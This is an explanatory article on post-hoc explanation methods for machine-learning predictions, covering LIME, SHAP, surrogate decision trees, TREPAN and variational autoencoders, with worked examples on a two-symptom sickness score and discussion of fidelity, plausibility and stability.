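# SHAP, LIME, surrogate decision trees and variational autoencoders as tools for explaining model predictions

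## What it means to explain a prediction after the fact

A prediction model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a number or a category, such as the probability that a borrower will default or the name of the animal in a photograph. Each item in the description is a feature, such as a person's income, a word in a text or a patch of an image. In machine learning, a training procedure fits the function to past cases, so nobody writes it by hand, and the functions that predict best are often too large for anyone to read. A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, sometimes a thousand, and a neural network may carry out millions of multiplications for a single prediction. The field of explainable artificial intelligence tries to give people an understandable account of what such models do. Its tools include LIME, SHAP, surrogate decision trees and variational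 autoencoders.

Researchers call a model a black box when users can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other, either because the model is too complex to follow or because its workings are secret. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) cites COMPAS, a score for the risk that an offender will commit another crime, whose maker does not disclose how it works. It also mentions a study of 500,000 credit records in which the scores from three American credit bureaus differed by at least fifty points for 29% of consumers. A borrower can see these scores but not which part of the file caused the difference.

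Post-hoc explanation involves training whichever model predicts best, then using a separate procedure to explain its behaviour. The alternative, for which there is a serious case, is to build a readable model from the start. Post-hoc procedures leave the model unchanged, so they don't reduce its predictive accuracy. Many need no access to the model's internals. They alter some inputs, record how the outputs change and summarise the results in a form people can understand.

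There is less agreement on what counts as an explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe an explanation as text or a picture that helps a person understand how the parts of an input relate to the prediction. In their example, a model diagnoses flu, and the doctor receives a short list in which sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the explanation as a model in its own right, "any interpretable approximation of the original model", which means that it leaves out part of what the original model does.

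### A model with two symptoms

Lundberg and Lee also give an example small enough to check by hand, in which a model assigns each patient a sickness score based on two features, fever and cough.

| Fever | Cough | Sickness score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | 5 |
| no | yes | 5 |
| yes | yes | 2 |

The table is the whole model, so nobody needs a tool to understand it. But people usually want to know something harder, such as how much the fever contributed when a patient has both symptoms and a score of 2.

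Without the fever, this patient would have scored 5 instead of 2, so the fever lowered the score by 3. But adding a fever to a patient with no symptoms raises the score from 0 to 5. The fever therefore changes the score by +5 or −3, depending on whether the patient already has a cough, and the cough's effect depends on the fever in the same way. Neither set of figures accounts for the prediction, because two contributions of +5 add up to 10 and two of −3 add up to −6, while the patient scores 2 points more than someone with no symptoms.

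Some algebra shows where the difficulty lies. Let $F$ equal 1 if the patient has a fever and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ do the same for the cough. Then

$$\text{score} = 5F + 5C - 8FC.$$

The last term is an interaction that applies only when both symptoms are present. Nothing in the model determines how to divide those −8 points between the fever and the cough. Whoever explains the prediction has to choose a rule for dividing them, and any single figure for the fever's contribution depends on that rule.

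A feature attribution is a set of such figures, one for each feature, expressing its share in a prediction. Lundberg and Lee write the common form as

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i,$$

where $M$ is the number of features, $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $\phi_0$ is a starting value and $\phi_i$ is the share of feature $i$. For the patient with both symptoms, start from the healthy score of 0. Shares of 5 for fever and −3 for cough add up to the right total. So do −3 and 5, and so do 1 and 1. None of these reproduces the whole table, and no other choice can. Matching the first three rows requires a starting value of 0 and shares of 5 and 5, which gives 10 in the fourth row, where the model gives 2.

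An attribution like this is a local explanation, because it accounts for one prediction. A global explanation describes the model over all its inputs, for instance by stating that patients with exactly one symptom score highest. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature important to the model as a whole may matter little near a particular case, and vice versa.

A global explanation is often a surrogate model, a simple, readable model trained to reproduce the outputs of a complex one. A crude surrogate for the sickness score would be the rule "5 if the patient has any symptom, otherwise 0". A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it matches the complex model. Guidotti and colleagues describe measuring it as ordinary accuracy, with the complex model's outputs treated as the correct answers. The crude rule agrees with the model in three of the four rows, so its fidelity is 75%.

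That percentage depends on which patients are in the test. In a clinic where only 5 patients in 100 have both symptoms, the same rule agrees with the model 95% of the time but is wrong about all five of those patients. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in LIME. LIME had better average fidelity than a competing method on fresh samples, but it did worse on 15 of 16 benchmarks when the test covered only the inputs that match an explanation's chosen features, which are the inputs a reader applies the explanation to.

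### Fidelity, accuracy and plausibility

*Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online book on interpretability, describes a stack of layers: the world, the data people collect from it, the model they fit to the data, and the explanation they give a human reader. Errors can arise between any two layers. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, separate two of these errors. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data, and descriptive accuracy is how well the explanation captures what the model has learned. Descriptive accuracy is close to what most of the literature on surrogates calls fidelity.

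Suppose a lending model is correct for 80 of 100 applicants, and a surrogate agrees with it on 95. If the only possible predictions are "repays" and "defaults", the surrogate is correct for between 75 and 85 of them. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would be correct for exactly 80, because it would repeat all 20 of the model's mistakes, which is useful to someone auditing the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. They contrast it with faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either property without the other.

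Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. When it misclassified one husky as a wolf, LIME's explanation highlighted the snow. That explanation is faithful to the model, but it is false as an account of what makes an animal a wolf, and nobody who knows wolves would find it plausible.

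It was useful for that reason. The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small, and part of the change may be due to the students seeing the same pictures a second time. Still, a tool that had highlighted the husky's muzzle would have looked more sensible and hidden the fault.

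"Accuracy about the world" can mean accuracy about what happened to patients under usual care or about what would happen without that care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a 1990s project in which researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One rule-based model learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the records was real, because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The rule would have been dangerously wrong for an asthmatic sent home. The researchers read it directly from the model, without a post-hoc tool, so fidelity was not in doubt. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) attributes the problem to how the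 model was used, since it estimated the risk under usual hospital care and its users wanted the risk without that care. A perfectly faithful explanation would not have fixed this mismatch, though it could have alerted a doctor to it.

The reverse case, a plausible explanation that misdescribes the model, is harder to notice. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads an explanation of a reoffending score and takes it for the model's real reasoning. They also show why a user's success with an explanation proves little about its faithfulness. A tool could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though none of the explanations described the model's reasoning.

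Lundberg and Lee devised the sickness score to compare explanation methods with human judgement. They asked 30 people recruited online to divide the credit for a score of 2 between the symptoms, and SHAP matched the most common answer more closely than the other methods did. Jacovi and Goldberg list the SHAP paper among those that conflate faithfulness with plausibility. The criticism seems fair, because the answers showed how people prefer to divide credit for an interaction, which the model does not determine. However, the participants knew the whole model, so a persuasive story about hidden workings could not have misled them.

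More recent experiments have measured these properties separately. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, studied image classifiers using pictures that contained a planted shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner that tended to appear with one class. Some training methods penalised a classifier when its attributions fell outside the object, and these improved the explanations far more than the behaviour. They raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures of the object alone improved behaviour more, with average gains of up to 4.8 points. In one setting, where the background strongly predicted the class, it also lowered the measured fidelity of all six explanation methods in the study, including LIME and SHAP.

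An explanation can seem plausible even to an expert who is looking for faults. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs after placing a faint watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. Five attribution methods, including a variant of SHAP, highlighted the watermark for these networks, which exploited it, but also for networks trained on pictures without watermarks. From the first result alone, an auditor would have concluded that the methods had detected a shortcut. Whether a test picture had the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. Some of this may be real sensitivity, because the networks trained without watermarks predicted slightly worse when one appeared. The study did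 not test LIME.

Fidelity is limited because it compares only outputs, and two models can agree on every output while computing them differently. For example, a program that looks up the sickness score in the table and one that evaluates $5F + 5C - 8FC$ can't be told apart by their outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that treating agreement in outputs as evidence of shared reasoning is an assumption. Since some loss of faithfulness is unavoidable, they recommend asking how faithful an explanation is for a given task or kind of input. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), different tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions vary between tasks and models.

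### What the four tools return

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) returns a short weighted list of the features that mattered for one prediction. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides one prediction among all its features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. A surrogate decision tree imitates the whole model with if-then rules. A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates realistic new inputs or altered versions of existing ones.

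Unlike the other three tools, a VAE is a generative model that was not designed to explain predictions. It consists of two neural networks. One compresses each input into a probability distribution over a few hidden variables, and the other generates data from values of those variables. In its standard form, a VAE learns from the inputs alone, without the black box's predictions, so it can help explain them only as part of another procedure. For example, an attribution method can use it to fill in features with realistic values, or a search can vary its hidden variables until the black box's prediction changes. Such a search produces a counterfactual explanation, which is a changed version of the input that would have received a different prediction. A VAE trained on a clinic's records could learn how often fever and cough occur together, but using it to explain the sickness score would require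 running the patient records it generates through the model that predicts the score.

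## LIME: fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a small linear model to the black box's outputs for altered versions of the case. The linear model's coefficients are the feature attribution. A linear model can rarely match a complex model everywhere, but it may match one well enough near a single case, much as a short stretch of a curve is almost straight.

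### The algorithm

Ribeiro and colleagues first translate the case into features a person can read, which may differ from the features the model uses. A text classifier may work on word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers, but the explanation refers to the words themselves. Each readable feature is coded 1 if present and 0 if absent, so the case being explained is a string of ones. The patient with a fever and a cough is (1, 1), and the same patient without the fever is (0, 1). The procedure then has five steps.

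1. Create perturbations by choosing at random how many features to keep, and then which ones.
2. Convert each perturbation back into the form the black box accepts and record the black box's output. For a classifier, this is the probability of one class, so each class needs its own explanation.
3. Give each perturbation a weight of $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original case. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
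4. Choose $K$ features with Lasso, a form of regression whose penalty on large coefficients pushes those of weak features to exactly zero.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, using only those $K$ features, and report its coefficients.

These steps approximate the solution to a general problem, which Ribeiro and colleagues write as

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2.$$

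Here $f$ is the black box, $G$ is a family of readable models and $g$ is one member of it. For each perturbation, $z'$ is its string of ones and zeros, $z$ is its original form and $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when $g$ agrees with $f$ near the case $x$. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ measures complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero coefficients in a linear model. In the 2016 experiments, the penalty ruled out any explanation with more than $K$ features. Finding the best $K$ features exactly would take too long, which is why LIME uses the Lasso step.

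The time LIME needs to explain a prediction depends mainly on how fast the black box runs. In 2016, using 5,000 perturbations on a laptop, it took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees. Explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

### Text, images and tables

LIME perturbs a text by removing some of its words. It perturbs an image by dividing it into superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels, and greying some of them out. In a photograph showing an acoustic guitar, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" 0.24. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to trace the mistake to the fretboard.

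The choice of readable features limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro. No set of patches can explain that prediction, because the sepia tone covers the whole picture.

Tables need more preparation, because a value such as income can't just be removed. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default procedure in LIME's public software. The software uses training data to divide each numerical feature into four bins, each holding about a quarter of the values. To create a perturbation, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from that bin. The readable feature equals 1 if the new value lies in the same bin as the original one. LIME can then report that an income between 20,000 and 35,000 lowered the score, which is more specific than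 reporting that income mattered.

Two applicants whose values all fall in the same bins receive the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if the model gives them different predictions. But a small change that moves one of an applicant's values into a different bin can produce a very different explanation.

The software also draws each feature independently, so it can combine values that rarely occur together. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) ran LIME without bins on American census data. A detector of unusual records flagged 36% of LIME's perturbations, compared with 10% of real records.

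### The sickness score again

The fever-and-cough model has only four possible inputs, so LIME's result for the patient with both symptoms can be worked out by hand. Suppose the kernel width is set so that each missing symptom halves an input's weight. The table shows the best linear fit with these weights and the best linear fit when all four inputs have equal weight.

| Fever | Cough | Sickness score | Weight | Fitted score | Fitted score with equal weights |
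|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2 | 1 | 2.89 | 4 |
| no | yes | 5 | 1/2 | 3.22 | 3 |
| yes | no | 5 | 1/2 | 3.22 | 3 |
| no | no | 0 | 1/4 | 3.56 | 2 |

With the halving weights, each symptom gets a coefficient of −1/3, so fever appears to have slightly lowered the score. With equal weights, each gets +1, so fever appears to have raised it. The two fits use the same model, patient and perturbations, and differ only in kernel width. Neither fit reproduces the patient's actual score of 2.

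A formula shows where the sign changes. Let $w$ be the factor by which each missing symptom reduces the weight, so that $w = \exp(-1/\sigma^2)$. The coefficient for either symptom is then

$$\frac{5w - 3}{1 + w}.$$

This is a weighted average of fever's two effects, −3 for a patient with a cough and +5 for one without. A very narrow kernel gives almost all the weight to the −3, the effect for this patient. As the kernel widens, the +5 counts for more, and the coefficient becomes positive once $w$ exceeds 3/5, at a width of about 1.4.

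Sources differ on the software's default kernel width. For a table with $d$ features, Garreau and von Luxburg give it as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, while Visani (2023), in *Meaningful Insights*, gives it as $0.75\sqrt{d}$. Garreau and von Luxburg also include an extra factor of 2 in the kernel, $\exp(-D^2/2\nu^2)$, where $\nu$ is the width. With that kernel and all four inputs equally common, fever's coefficient is about +0.34 under the first default and +0.13 under the second. Both are positive, so the explanation would suggest that fever raised the patient's score, even though the patient would have scored 3 points higher without it.

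### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which words each prediction used. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive reviews of books and DVDs from negative ones, and restricted both so that no prediction used more than ten words. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered over 90% of the words that the models used. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because a single removal often leaves a tree's output unchanged. The test didn't check the size or sign of the coefficients LIME gave to the words.

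Another experiment used a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of the test messages, but LIME's explanations included words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test messages came from the same source, so measuring accuracy on them couldn't reveal that the classifier relied on header words.

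The researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject to measure how well the classifier would work outside the newsgroup data. Its accuracy on these pages was 57.3%, little better than guessing. They then removed many of the misleading words by hand and trained a second version. It scored higher than the first on the web pages (69.0%) but lower on the newsgroup test (88.6%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier.

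The researchers then showed explanations of six messages to people recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, and asked them to choose between the two classifiers. Participants were good at identifying the better one. They did best with LIME but also did well with the simpler method of removing words one at a time, so part of the benefit came from seeing influential words, whichever method had found them.

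Other participants improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people took part in the first round, and the researchers retrained a separate classifier for each person. Two more rounds with new participants produced 250 classifiers, which on average did much better on the web pages. Each path from the original classifier to a final one took about 11 minutes of human work. This worked because the faults were visible as words, and anyone who knew a little about religion could see that "Posting" was irrelevant. The husky-and-wolf test similarly relied on the students knowing that snow is not part of the animal.

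### Choosing which predictions to show

Participants in these experiments could read only a few explanations, so it mattered which messages were chosen to be explained. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed submodular pick, a method that selects a small set of cases whose explanations together cover the most important features across the data.

The method explains every case and records the absolute values of the coefficients in a table $W$, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. The importance of feature $j$ is $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, so a feature that appears in many explanations scores highly. The value of a set of cases is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations. Each feature counts only once, so adding a case does not raise the value if the set already covers all the features in its explanation.

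Finding the best set of cases is computationally hard, so submodular pick adds one case at a time, always the one that increases the total most. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total. People chose between the two newsgroup classifiers more accurately when submodular pick selected the messages than when they were selected at random. The method needs features that mean the same thing in every case, as words do. Ribeiro and colleagues left extending it to images for later work, because a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

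### What the coefficients measure

The 2016 experiments left open how to interpret the size of a coefficient. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied this mathematically for linear black boxes. They found that each LIME coefficient is proportional to the rate at which the model's output changes with that feature. Together, these rates form the model's gradient. Features that the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

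However, the constant of proportionality differs between features. In one example, the model was $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight further features that had no effect. With a kernel width of 1, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, even though the two slopes are equal in size. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient for $x_2$ was zero, but the one for $x_1$ was not. A user would have concluded that the model ignored a feature on which half of its output depended. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against relying much on the values of the coefficients.

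That analysis measured distance between the features' actual values, whereas the public software counts how many features have moved to another bin. Garreau and von Luxburg studied the default software and found that when the model being explained is linear, the width no longer affects LIME's coefficients, but the bins do. LIME's coefficient for a feature is the model's slope for that feature multiplied by the difference between the average value in the case's own bin and the mean of the averages in the other bins.

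Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the case has a value of 1. With four bins, the bin averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The case lies in the third bin, where the multiplier is about 3.3. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The case lies in the middle bin, where the multiplier is 0, so the feature drops out of the explanation however strongly the model depends on it. For nonlinear models the width matters again, even in the default software. Garreau and von Luxburg trained such a model on wine data, and one coefficient changed sign as they varied the width.

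Similar results exist for text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that LIME's coefficients are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), the coefficient of a patch in a smooth image model is close to the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated gradients attribute a prediction to pixels by adding up the model's slopes along a path from a reference image to the actual one.

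A good kernel width is hard to choose. If the kernel is too wide, the linear model has to describe a large region where the black box may curve, and if it is too narrow, few perturbations carry any weight. Visani found that a narrower kernel generally gives a closer fit to the black box but less repeatable explanations. His method OptiLIME makes this compromise explicit by requiring the user to choose how close the fit must be, then looking for the widest kernel that achieves it.

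A local surrogate can also fit well on average but poorly near the case being explained. Burger fitted local surrogates to a neural network at 50 points near the boundary between two classes, using logistic regression instead of LIME's own software. The average squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 in the region closest to each point. Only 4.3% of the samples fell in that region, so their errors hardly affected the overall average.

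The problem gets worse with many features, because all the perturbations lie at similar distances from the case. When Visani applied LIME to a credit-scoring model with 100 features, almost all the coefficients were small and similar in size, so the explanation didn't separate the important features from the rest.

### Different answers on different runs

The sickness score has only four possible inputs, so LIME can try them all. A text with 30 distinct words has more than a billion possible perturbations, of which LIME samples a few thousand. Another run draws a different sample and may give different coefficients or a different list of features.

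Visani measured LIME's stability with two indices. The variables stability index is the average proportion of selected features that two runs share. The coefficients stability index is the proportion of pairs of runs in which the confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap, averaged over features. He ran LIME ten times on one applicant from a credit-scoring dataset, asking for seven features each time. With one group of settings, the indices were 89% and 93%. With a narrower kernel and a much smaller penalty on large coefficients, they fell to 14% and 57%. Because he changed both settings at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the narrower kernel.

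*GLIME* (2023) proves an upper bound on the number of samples LIME needs for a stable answer, meaning that its coefficients are close to their long-run values with high probability. The bound contains the factors $2^{4d}$ and $e^{4/\sigma^2}$, so each extra feature multiplies it by at least 16, and reducing the width $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice.

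Burger's tests on census data give a more practical idea of the variation. For 250 people, he fitted LIME's linear model to a random forest's predictions, using 1,500 samples based on similar real records. Redrawing the sample in the same way changed the most important feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling the sample's columns, which breaks the links between features, changed it in 16% to 20% of cases. The models fitted to these samples predicted the forest's outputs for other similar people almost equally well, with average squared errors between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so a good fit doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

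LIME's sampling method gave a different top feature from Burger's reference sample in 90% of cases, and its average error was 0.017. Burger's samples stayed much closer to the original case, so the 90% figure reflects the different choice of neighbourhood as well as any fault in LIME's sampling. It measures disagreement between the two methods, not between repeated runs of LIME.

LIME's stability also depends on the model being explained. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) tested LIME on models that predict the outcome of business processes from the steps so far. For a neural network, LIME tended to be less stable on datasets with longer sequences of steps, with a correlation of −0.66. The correlation was only −0.16 for XGBoost, a model made of many small decision trees.

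### Remedies and newer variants

One remedy is to take more samples. S-LIME (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) uses a statistical test to determine how many perturbations a stable explanation needs. Other methods make the explanation depend less on the random sample. BayLIME combines the fitted coefficients with prior estimates, for example from explanations of similar cases. DLIME replaces random perturbations with real records from the training data, so every run gives the same explanation. Visani objects that there may be few real records near an unusual case, so DLIME must either use too few points or include distant ones.

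*ITL-LIME* (2025) addresses this shortage by borrowing real records from a related dataset. In one test with a neural network, its repeated runs selected identical features, while the overlap between runs was 79% for standard LIME and 97% for S-LIME. DLIME also scored 100%, but its explanations matched the black box less closely. Any method without random steps is perfectly repeatable, even if its explanations are inaccurate, so this score must be read alongside a measure of fidelity. *ABLE* (2025) uses a stricter definition of stability, which also requires an explanation to stay similar when the case itself changes slightly. It builds its local models from adversarial pairs, which are similar inputs that the black box classifies differently.

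More realistic perturbations don't necessarily make explanations more stable. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) presents LILI, which fills the removed patches of a photograph with realistic generated content instead of grey. Over ten runs on each of 100 images, the agreement between rankings of the top ten patches was 0.85 for LILI and 0.89 for ordinary LIME, where 1 means complete agreement. Realistic filling may still be worthwhile, since a grey patch can affect a classifier in ways unrelated to the missing object. Some LIME variants generate realistic neighbours with a variational autoencoder.

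In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) list almost fifty variants of LIME. They found no available code for about half of them, and many papers compared a new variant only with the original LIME, so it is hard to say which variant is best. Variants have continued to appear. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) extends LIME to generative models and replaces its usual distance with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution has to shift to become another. Kernel SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, keeps LIME's weighted regression but uses different weights.

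None of these changes helps when a linear model fits the black box poorly. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME had difficulty finding the locally important features of a model that follows different rules in different regions. Some variants therefore replace the linear model with a tree. LIMEtree uses regression trees, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses trees that incorporate neural networks, which fit more closely but take more computation. For the sickness score, an ordinary tree that splits on fever and then on cough would reproduce all four rows exactly.

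## Surrogate decision trees: imitating the whole model

A surrogate decision tree is a set of nested if-then rules fitted to a black box's outputs. LIME's linear model describes the neighbourhood of one case, while a surrogate tree usually covers every input the model might receive. A tree can also represent interactions, such as the one between fever and cough, without anyone having to specify them in advance. (Tree SHAP, despite its name, is not a surrogate. It computes SHAP values for models that already consist of trees.)

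### How a tree grows

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of tests, such as whether a patient is over 50. Each test sends the case down one of two branches until the case reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. The tests along the way form a rule, such as "if a patient is over 50 and has high cholesterol, the risk is high". *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about decision trees, treats this rule as the explanation of the tree's prediction.

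The standard algorithm, CART, starts with all the cases in one group. It tries every feature and every threshold, then keeps the split that makes the two new groups most uniform. When the predictions are categories, a common measure is the Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_y p_y^2$, where $p_y$ is the share of the group in category $y$. Suppose 60 of 100 patients are high-risk, so the impurity is 0.48. A split divides them into two groups of 50, one with 45 high-risk patients and the other with 15. Their impurities are 0.18 and 0.42, which average 0.30, so the split reduces the impurity by 0.18. When the predictions are numbers, CART chooses the split that most reduces the squared error. The algorithm repeats the search inside each new group until the groups are uniform or the tree reaches a size limit.

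This procedure is greedy, because it takes the best immediate split without looking ahead. Finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, as *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes, so most software builds trees greedily. Exact methods have become more practical as computers have improved. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), they could also fit surrogates if researchers replaced the true labels with the black box's outputs.

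### Training on the model's outputs

That replacement is the main difference between a surrogate tree and an ordinary one. The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect inputs, which may be the original training data, new records or synthetic cases.
2. Run the black box on them and record its outputs.
3. Fit a tree to those outputs, usually with a limit on its size.
4. Compare the tree with the black box on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

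A surrogate tree learns from the model's predictions, so it doesn't need the true outcomes. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, but its model can score an invented borrower immediately, so the surrogate can have as much labelled data as it needs. An ordinary tree, by contrast, runs short of data as it grows, because each split divides what is left. With 400 patients, four levels of even splits leave only 25 in each group, too few to choose a fifth split reliably.

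For categories, fidelity is usually the agreement rate between the tree $T$ and the black box $f$ on a set of $n$ test inputs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[T(x_i) = f(x_i)].$$

For numerical outputs, the usual measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f(x_i) - T(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(x_i) - \bar f)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the black box's average output. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the tree does no better than always predicting the average.

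An overall figure can hide errors on rare cases, as it did for the crude sickness rule. For unbalanced data, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes calculating fidelity separately for each class. If a model approves 95 of 100 applicants, a tree that approves everyone scores 95% overall, but 100% on approvals and 0% on rejections. *ReasonX* gives the fidelity of each leaf, so a reader can see which rules to trust. A tree with an overall fidelity of 91.5% might agree with the model on 95% of the 900 cases in one leaf but only 60% of the 100 cases in another.

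A high-fidelity surrogate can still miss what makes the model useful. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found surrogates that closely matched a neural network but predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### What each extra split buys

The sickness score shows how much can depend on adding one more level to the tree. If its four possible patients are equally common, their scores of 0, 5, 5 and 2 have an average of 3, and the squared differences from that average add up to 18.

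| Tree | Leaves | Predicted scores | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 1 | 3 for everyone | 0 |
| Fever | 2 | 2.5 without fever, 3.5 with fever | 1/18 (5.6%) |
| Fever, then cough only for patients without fever | 3 | 0 and 5 without fever, 3.5 with fever | 3/4 (75%) |
| Fever, then cough for everyone | 4 | 0, 5, 5 and 2 | 1 (100%) |

In the two-leaf tree, fever appears to add one point to the score. This is the average of its two effects, +5 and −3, so the tree doesn't show the interaction. Only the low $R^2$ indicates that the tree is missing something.

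The first split removes only 1 of the 18 units of squared error, and the second level of splits removes the other 17. A greedy algorithm that required each split to remove at least a tenth of the error would therefore stop before making any split. If patients with both symptoms scored 0 instead of 2, the first split would remove no error, although two levels of splits would still reproduce the model perfectly.

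The result also depends on the mix of patients. Burger defines fidelity only relative to a stated distribution of inputs, which can differ from the one used to fit the surrogate. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients have no symptoms, 22.5% have only a fever, 22.5% have only a cough and 5% have both. If we refit a tree with one split on fever to these patients, it now explains 28% of the variation and fever appears to add 2.9 points, even though the model being explained hasn't changed.

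Small trees imitate some other models much better. If a model's output rises linearly with a single, uniformly distributed feature, a tree whose $k$ leaves cover equal intervals has an $R^2$ of $1 - 1/k^2$. Two leaves give 75%, four give 94% and eight give 98%. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) plots fidelity against a tree's depth and number of leaves to show the trade-off between fidelity and size, and doesn't recommend a single size.

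*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that converts any random forest or boosted ensemble of trees into the smallest single tree that computes the same function. This surrogate has perfect fidelity, but it can be enormous. For example, suppose an ensemble has 20 one-split trees, each testing a different yes-or-no feature, and the trees add 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to the score. The ensemble has over a million possible outputs, so a single tree that reproduces it needs over a million leaves.

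### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying a neural network. It needs no access to the network's internals, so it would also work with other kinds of model.

TREPAN first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's predictions. Before choosing a split, it needs at least 1,000 examples that satisfy all the tests leading to that point in the tree. If there are too few training examples, it generates more and uses the network to label them. It draws each feature's value separately from a distribution fitted to the training data, so, like LIME's software, it can produce combinations of values that rarely occur.

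Most tree algorithms of the time finished one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead expands whichever node $n$ offers the most room for improvement, as measured by

$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node. A node that receives 40% of cases and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A node that receives 10% of cases and agrees on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. This makes good use of a limited number of nodes, which Craven and Shavlik capped at 15, not counting leaves. A branch ends earlier if TREPAN is 95% confident that at least 95% of the cases there belong to one class.

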